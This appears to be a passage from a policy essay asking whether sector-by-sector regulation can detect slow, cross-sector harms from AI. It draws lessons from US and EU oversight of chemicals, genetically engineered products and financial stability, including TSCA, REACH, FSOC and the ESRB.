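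For businesses more generally, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that three developers received 88 per cent of companies' spending on language models. Anthropic had 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some caution. Customers can leave a developer, since Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share had been about 50 per cent two years before. Companies are less tied to their model than to their cloud provider.

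AI caused only part of this. Amazon and Microsoft dominated cloud services before ChatGPT existed. AI adds a new layer of shared suppliers and may also strengthen the cloud providers' position, because companies often access AI models through their existing cloud service.

On 20 October 2025, an error in the software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted services that relied on its data centres in Virginia. Lloyds Bank's customers had trouble reaching their accounts, the British tax authority's website faltered, and Canvas, a teaching platform used by many American schools and universities, stopped working. Financial supervisors, a tax authority and education authorities all had the same problem that morning.

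This comes closest to the evidence that a critic of sectoral oversight needs, but it is incomplete. Like the CrowdStrike failure, the outage struck several sectors at once, but it does not show that the bank's trouble made the school's worse. That could happen if they competed for the same engineers or spare capacity, like the five emergency services that had all booked the same reserve of call handlers, but nobody seems to have measured it. Such outages are also sudden and usually end within a day, as blackouts do. The dependence behind them grows slowly, and nothing visibly goes wrong while it does.

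Financial supervisors in the EU and Britain have some power over such suppliers. The CMA covers the whole economy, but looks mainly at competition. It could make switching easier, which would help a bank find a substitute, but it does not check whether banks, schools and hospitals have all chosen the same supplier.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people's declining influence over the economy, culture and the state, a broader change that separate studies of jobs, skills and opinions might all miss. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, how much popular content AI produces, how deep people's relationships with AI become, and AI's role in courts and policymaking.

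Statistical offices already collect some related figures. National accounts record how much income goes to labour, and the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The international standard for national accounts, revised in 2025, recommends that countries report AI separately within software investment. Outside government, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard, built with ADP, that tracks monthly US employment by workers' age and their occupations' exposure to AI. A fall in labour's share of income would be an important warning, but none of these series records who makes a company's decisions.

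AI's share of GDP is hard to define. Suppose a bank pays ten loan officers $100,000 a year each, then replaces them with a model that costs $200,000 a year and lends exactly as they did. The bank's annual wage bill falls by $1 million and its profit rises by $800,000. AI's contribution is $200,000 if statisticians count what the bank pays the developer, and $1 million if they count the work the model replaced. The indicator could therefore be five times as large under one reasonable definition as under another.

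Counting decisions raises a similar problem. If a manager approves 99 of every 100 loans that a model recommends, a survey could record either the manager or the model as the decision-maker. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use among the largest firms jumped when it broadened its question, which suggests that the wording would matter a great deal. If a statistical office chose one definition and kept to it, the count of decisions made by models would mean little in any single year, but a steady rise over ten years would still be informative.

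### Why missing evidence settles little

Defenders of sectoral oversight can reasonably say that nobody has shown a slow harm from AI that reinforces itself across sectors. How reassuring this is depends on how likely someone would have been to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is eroding skills in many professions at once. If a well-equipped body would detect this four times out of five, never raised false alarms and had found nothing, the chance would fall to about 8 per cent. If the existing patchwork of regulators and academics would detect it only one time in ten, their silence would lower the chance only to about 28 per cent. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because no authority has the job of looking.

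By the same reasoning, critics cannot cite a lack of data as evidence that an unmeasured harm exists. A critic who treats every gap in the statistics as a warning could never be proved wrong.

Much of the existing evidence comes from data collected for other purposes. ADP keeps its records to run payrolls, and the Polish centres could compare detection rates because hospitals already count adenomas. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the main official surveys either lack the detail needed to follow young workers in exposed jobs or are too imprecise. On the other side of that dispute, the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* also calls for better data, specifically on which workplaces have adopted AI, so that economists can separate AI's effects from those of remote work.

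Some of these measurements will be harder to make once nearly every doctor and loan officer works with AI, because few will be left who can show what unaided work looks like. A financial supervisor who wants to know in 2036 whether loan officers have lost their judgement will need a record of how well they judged applications before they relied on a model. Someone has to collect that record while loan officers still judge applications without one.

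## What happened when oversight crossed sectors: chemicals, biotechnology and finance

Governments have tried quite different ways of dealing with harms that cross sectors. In 1976 the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals, whatever their use. In 1986 the White House decided that genetically engineered products needed no new law and divided them among existing agencies. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and the European Union each created a board of officials to look for dangers to the whole financial system. If cross-sector bodies generally do better than sector regulators, the difference should be visible in their records.

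### Chemicals already on the market

American companies once put polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which hardly burn, in electrical transformers, paint, sealants and copying paper. By the late 1960s scientists were finding them in fish, birds and breast milk. Separate laws dealt with air, water, workplaces and food, but none gave officials general power to stop companies from making dangerous chemicals. The amounts a person absorbed from each source could also add up in her body, even if each was within its legal limit.

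Congress tried to close this gap with the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which President Ford signed in October 1976. The act let the EPA restrict a chemical at any stage from manufacture to disposal. It left out pesticides, food and medicines, which already had regulators. Congress also ordered the EPA to phase out PCBs.

The act regulated existing chemicals much less strictly than new ones. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that more than 55,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and companies could go on selling those without testing them. Around 1980 the EPA had the staff and money to start only two or three control actions a year on existing chemicals. Most of the 55,000 may have been harmless, but if one in a hundred needed action, the EPA would have taken more than 180 years to start those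 actions at three a year.

The EPA also had trouble getting evidence. *Chemical Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the agency had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could require companies to provide data, but without that data it often had little evidence of risk. An AI regulator under the same rule would have to show that a model was probably eroding doctors' skills before it could require the developer to disclose how many clinics used it.

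### The asbestos ban of 1989

To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show with substantial evidence that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome restriction that would protect people. Asbestos, which manufacturers used in pipes, roofing and brakes, looked like an easy case because it causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA began work in 1979 and in 1989 ordered companies to phase out nearly all asbestos products.

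In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges objected that the agency had not properly considered milder measures, such as warning labels or controls on particular products. By their reckoning, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

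That question was reasonable for roof shingles. But for a substance with dozens of uses, the agency would have to work out the costs and benefits of several alternatives for each use, and ten years of work had not been enough. The EPA did not ban another use of an existing chemical under the act until 2019.

In 2009, GAO counted only five existing chemicals that the EPA had restricted since 1976. Even that count overstates the EPA's record, because Congress had ordered the restrictions on PCBs, a court had thrown out most of the asbestos ban, and the other three rules each dealt with a single use or type of waste. The count leaves out new chemicals, which companies sometimes changed or withdrew when the EPA raised concerns. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) had already suggested that Congress reduce the EPA's burden of proof, which Congress did in 2016.

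### The 2016 reform in court

The 2016 amendments dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction and made it easier for the EPA to order tests. The agency must now work through existing chemicals and decide whether each presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs" (the new law, quoted in *Labor Council v. EPA*, 2021). If a chemical does, the EPA must restrict it enough to remove the unreasonable risk. The agency still considers costs when it chooses between restrictions.

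The EPA started with ten chemicals and by the end of 2024 had issued final rules for five, all of which opponents had challenged in court. One was methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose fumes can kill someone working in a closed room. In 2020 the EPA examined 53 uses of it and found an unreasonable risk in 47, according to The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*. In 2022, under a new administration, the agency instead judged the chemical as a whole and stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment. Its 2024 rule would have ended all but 13 uses.

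On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out both the 2022 finding and the 2024 rule. The court held that the EPA must judge each use separately and must take protective equipment into account where there is good evidence that workers use it. It also criticised the agency for basing its short-term exposure limit on one study of twelve people. That limit was 16 parts per million, whereas the federal workplace regulator allows 125, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, point out that the act's requirement for substantial evidence is stricter than the standard American agencies usually have to meet.

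The ruling should concern supporters of developer-level regulation. Under a statute worded like TSCA, an AI agency might have to judge the shared model separately in the clinic, the bank and the school before restricting it, and so do much of the sector regulators' work. A legislature could avoid this by stating that the agency may judge a model as a whole.

Methylene chloride also shows what a cross-sector power can add. The workplace regulator had enforced limits on it for about 25 years, but could not protect somebody stripping a bathtub at home. The EPA's 2019 rule covered paint strippers sold to consumers, and a different appeals court rejected the challenges to it in 2021.

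In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit left another EPA rule in place. The rule, issued in 2024, bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The EPA issued it 45 years after starting work on an asbestos ban, and it does not cover the asbestos already in old buildings.

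The chrysotile ban survived only because no challenger had shown a right to sue. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, wrote that the industry groups' opening brief did not identify their members or explain how the rule injured them. Unions and health groups wanted stricter rules, but the court held that general claims about a higher risk of exposure were not enough to establish standing, according to The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. Lawsuits over gradual risks would face the same problem, because a citizen who believed that AI was eroding skills in several professions would struggle to show that a regulator's inaction had injured her in particular.

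The reform has not solved the EPA's staff shortage either. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency had issued no test orders under the act since October 2024. On 1 June 2026 it had a backlog of 571 submissions about new chemicals and new uses, most of which it was supposed to review within 90 days. A former head of the EPA's chemicals office told a Senate committee in March that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*.

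Chemicals are in some ways easier to regulate than AI. Methylene chloride is the same substance in every factory, and no manufacturer can update it overnight. Scientists can measure how much of it a person breathes at work and at home and add the two together, but they have no comparable unit for the skill a person loses by relying on AI.

### Registration in Europe

The European Union put the burden of proof on companies in 2006 with a regulation called REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals). A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards, with more data required for larger quantities. The duty also applies to chemicals that were already on the market, which companies had to register in stages up to 2018. Companies have now registered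 more than 20,000 substances.

GAO contrasted the EPA's failure on asbestos with the EU's success in largely banning it. But REACH was not responsible for that ban, which the EU agreed on in 1999, before REACH existed. REACH's main achievement is to require companies in nearly every industry to provide data on chemicals before selling them. The data are not always good. German officials checked a sample of registrations and found that many lacked required information. Restricting a chemical under REACH can still take years, but European officials can demand data before they have evidence of harm.

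### Biotechnology without a new law

The Reagan administration took the opposite approach to genetic engineering. Its *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, published in June 1986, relied on existing statutes. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, the policy rested on the premise that genetic engineering itself posed no special risk, so regulators should judge products by their characteristics rather than by how they were made. Defenders of sectoral oversight say much the same about AI. A 1986 statement held by the Reagan Library shows that the White House also hoped to protect America's lead in the industry. British ministers now have a similar hope for Britain's AI industry.

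The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversaw plants, the EPA pesticides and certain microbes, and the FDA food and medicines. One crop could fall under all three agencies. Some engineered maize, for example, produces its own insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. The USDA considers whether the maize could harm other plants, the EPA whether the insecticide is safe, and the FDA whether the maize is safe to eat.

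This mostly worked, but it ran into trouble when a product approved for one use ended up in another. In 1998 the EPA approved a Bt maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because its protein had some features of a food allergen. American grain dealers mix maize from many farms, and in 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products. Federal scientists tested 28 people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein was responsible. The EPA stopped approving such crops for feed alone. A chatbot's "not for diagnosis" disclaimer also depends on keeping uses separate, with even less to enforce it.

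Remits also depended on how a product was made. USDA's power came from a law on plant pests, which covered most early engineered crops because their makers had inserted the genes with a bacterium that infects plants or had used DNA from a plant virus. In 2011 USDA concluded that the law gave it no power over a lawn grass engineered to tolerate weedkiller, because its maker had used no material from a plant pest, though this made no difference to the grass's safety. USDA rewrote its rules in 2020 to give more weight to a plant's new traits, but a federal court threw out the new rules in December 2024 and the department went back to the old ones.

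Animals fitted the old statutes worst. AquaBounty, an American company, engineered an Atlantic salmon that reaches market size in about half the usual time. The FDA regulated the fish by treating its added DNA as a veterinary drug. The company first approached the agency in 1995 and got approval in 2015. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild, a question some way from its usual expertise. *Stunted Harvest*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, contrasts such delays with the FDA's review of insulin from engineered bacteria, which took less than half a year. But insulin was a medicine, the kind of product the FDA knew how to assess.

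The British company Oxitec engineered male mosquitoes whose offspring die young, in order to shrink the population that spreads diseases such as dengue and Zika. The Future of Life Institute uses the dispute over who should regulate this insect to show how hard it can be to choose between agencies with overlapping roles. The FDA first treated it as an animal drug. Under a rule the agencies settled on in 2017, the EPA regulates a mosquito if its maker says it is for reducing mosquito numbers, and the FDA regulates it if the maker says it is for preventing disease. The EPA allowed a trial in 2020, and Oxitec released its first mosquitoes in Florida the following year.

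### Weeds that survive the weedkiller

The biotechnology case most relevant to gradual risk is the spread of weeds that can survive glyphosate, a common weedkiller. In 1996 American farmers began planting soybeans that could also survive it, which let them spray whole fields. They relied on it so heavily that the few resistant weeds multiplied and spread. The problem grew out of many farmers' decisions over many seasons, with no clear turning point.

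Each of the three agencies had reviewed its own part. The soybeans were not a plant pest, were safe to eat, and were sprayed with an EPA-approved product. In a 2013 case about engineered alfalfa, an appeals court confirmed that the USDA could not use its plant-pest powers to deal with the effects of heavier spraying.

The EPA, however, had power over the weedkiller and knew how to deal with resistance. It required farmers who planted Bt crops to also grow some ordinary plants, so that insects without resistance would survive and breed with the resistant ones. It imposed nothing comparable for glyphosate while the problem was growing. By the test for structural insufficiency, the EPA failed to use a power it already had, which is not a flaw in sectoral oversight. This failure also fits Buzbee's account of why authorities that share a problem leave it to each other.

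Official reviews reflect this mixed record. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found no convincing evidence that engineered crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones, but called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. After consulting the public that year, the White House updated the framework in January 2017. The update explained more clearly which agency handled what but kept the same division of responsibilities. In a second report, also in 2017, the National Academies warned that some future products might fall outside every agency's remit, and that the agencies might lack the staff and expertise to keep up.

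The framework therefore supports the case for sectoral oversight of individual products' safety, but offers less support when effects are slow and combined. The comparison with AI is imperfect because engineers usually give a crop a new trait, such as glyphosate tolerance, for one purpose, so the three agencies had far fewer uses to divide among them than AI regulators would.

### Sound banks that failed together

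Before 2008, bank supervisors mainly checked whether each bank had enough capital, meaning its own money, to absorb its likely losses, and banks often passed. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, still counted as "well capitalised" when regulators closed it in September 2008.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how sound banks can cause each other to fail. Ten banks each have $100 billion of assets, including $40 billion of the same kind of mortgage investment, and each has $6 billion of capital. The rules require capital equal to at least 5 per cent of assets, so every bank passes.

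Then the mortgage investments lose 5 per cent of their value. Each bank loses $2 billion, which leaves capital of $4 billion against assets of $98 billion, or about 4.1 per cent. A bank can get back to 5 per cent by selling $18 billion of the investments and using the money to repay debt. If only one bank did this, other investors would probably buy the investments at close to the market price.

But all ten banks have to sell, so $180 billion of the same investments reaches the market at once. If that pushes the price down another 10 per cent, each bank loses a further $2 billion on what it still holds. Its capital falls to about 2.6 per cent of its assets, even before counting losses on the sales, and it has to sell again. If an inspector had asked each bank beforehand whether it could recover by selling investments, all ten would have given a plausible yes.

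Something similar happened with American mortgages, and lenders made it worse by refusing to renew banks' short-term loans. The insurer AIG had also guaranteed mortgage investments for many large banks. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, and a federal regulator of savings banks was responsible for the group, but nobody had prepared for the possibility that AIG couldn't pay all those banks at once. The US government committed $182 billion to rescuing it.

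In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators found a better method, testing the 19 largest American banking groups against the same hypothetical recession at the same time. The regulators told ten of the groups to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. These stress tests became a regular part of supervision. They work partly because supervisors already have detailed figures from every large bank and can order a weak one to raise capital.

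### Boards that can warn

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the main financial regulators. It can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the country's financial stability. A research office at the Treasury can collect data for the council. Otherwise the council mostly has to persuade its own members to use their powers.

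The Financial Stability Oversight Council used its main power on four companies: AIG, the lender GE Capital, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge in Washington ruled in its favor because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, had assumed heavy losses for other firms without estimating them properly, and had ignored what the decision would cost MetLife. The government later dropped its appeal. The council released the other three between 2016 and 2018 and has not used this power on a new company since.

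GE Capital had sold off much of its business before its release from supervision, so supervision may have done some good. Persuasion has also worked at times. In 2012 the council publicly proposed reforms to money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts, after the securities regulator had failed to agree on any. The regulator adopted reforms in 2014, but they did not prevent a rush of withdrawals from some of these funds in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in. GAO concluded in 2016 that the council lacked the authority to ensure a response to the risks it found, and suggested that Congress consider changing the law.

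The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which began work in 2011, has a similar purpose but weaker powers. It brings together central bankers and financial supervisors from across the EU. It can issue warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must follow it or explain why they have not.

In 2016 the board warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. In 2019 it sent formal recommendations to six of them because they had not dealt with the risks adequately. The board moved faster when the pandemic began, and in May 2020 it advised that financial firms should hold back dividends. But the European Central Bank had already asked the banks it supervises to do this in March, so it is hard to say how much difference the board's advice made.

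### What the boards have said about AI

The ESRB has examined AI in more depth. In December 2025 its scientific advisers published a report on whether features of AI could create or amplify risks to the financial system. According to the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), the report calls for a measured response, possibly including changes to the rules that keep financial firms solvent. It also discusses AI's effects on labour markets and the role of trust (European Systemic Risk Board, 2025). In July 2026 the board described the most advanced models as a "paradigm shift for cybersecurity", according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*.

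FSOC has put more emphasis on encouraging AI. The minutes of its December 2025 meeting record working groups on AI, market resilience, household resilience and crisis preparedness, and a plan to develop a "pro-growth agenda" (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025). Orrick's *Financial Stability Oversight Council meets, prioritizes reducing burdens and technological risks* (2025) calls that month's annual report a significant change of approach, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now treated economic growth and security as the foundations of financial stability.

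The council then held four roundtables with banks and technology companies. According to U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, they were meant to find the most valuable uses of AI and ways to spread them safely, though they also covered financial stability. Bessent (2026) told senators in February that the council was "closely monitoring emerging risks". The council heard about the working group and the roundtables in July, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). None of these activities included an order to anyone.

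Both boards bring together regulators, but only from finance. Like the supervisors of banks' technology suppliers, they would consider an AI developer's other customers only if finance was at risk. Financial overseers also have daily prices and quarterly balance sheets, all in a common unit, and everybody can see the withdrawals when confidence collapses. A body overseeing skills or public debate would have neither comparable data nor such a clear sign of trouble.

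### Mandate, data, power and speed

The five arrangements differ in what they cover, how they get information and what they can make anyone do:

| Arrangement | Mandate | Data | Power to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA under TSCA | Most industrial chemicals | Before 2016, the EPA had to show risk before requiring tests | Bans and limits, if courts uphold them | Asbestos: 1979 to 2024 |
| REACH | Most chemicals sold in the EU | Companies supply it as a condition of sale | Bans, limits and permits | Registration of old chemicals: 2007 to 2018 |
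| Coordinated Framework | Engineered products, divided between agencies | Each agency collects its own | Each agency uses its own powers | Salmon: 1995 to 2015 |
| FSOC | Threats to American financial stability | Members and a research office supply it | Stricter supervision for single companies, otherwise advice | First companies designated in 2013, three years after the law |
| ESRB | Threats to EU financial stability | Members supply it | Warnings and recommendations | Dividend advice within three months of the pandemic |

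A wide mandate did not make up for a lack of data or power. From 1976, the EPA could on paper control almost any industrial chemical, but it controlled hardly any. With the grid standards, by contrast, engineers had understood the danger for decades before Congress made the rules binding.

The boards could speak quickly because their statements weren't binding. Binding decisions took longer, partly because the people they affected could challenge them in court. Those challenges are useful, since judges in the methylene chloride and MetLife cases found real weaknesses in the government's reasoning. But the asbestos and MetLife rulings both required officials to assess the likely harm or the cost of acting in more detail than they had. Such estimates may be mostly guesswork when a harm is slow, unprecedented and spread across sectors. A US body overseeing AI's combined effects would probably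 lose similar cases unless Congress specified how much uncertainty the body could act under.

Speed also depends on who is in office. The EPA assessed methylene chloride differently in 2020 and 2022, and FSOC changed its idea of financial stability when its chairman changed. A loss of skill that developed over twenty years would span at least five American presidential terms. An overseer that redefined its task after each election might never collect consistent figures for long enough to detect the loss.
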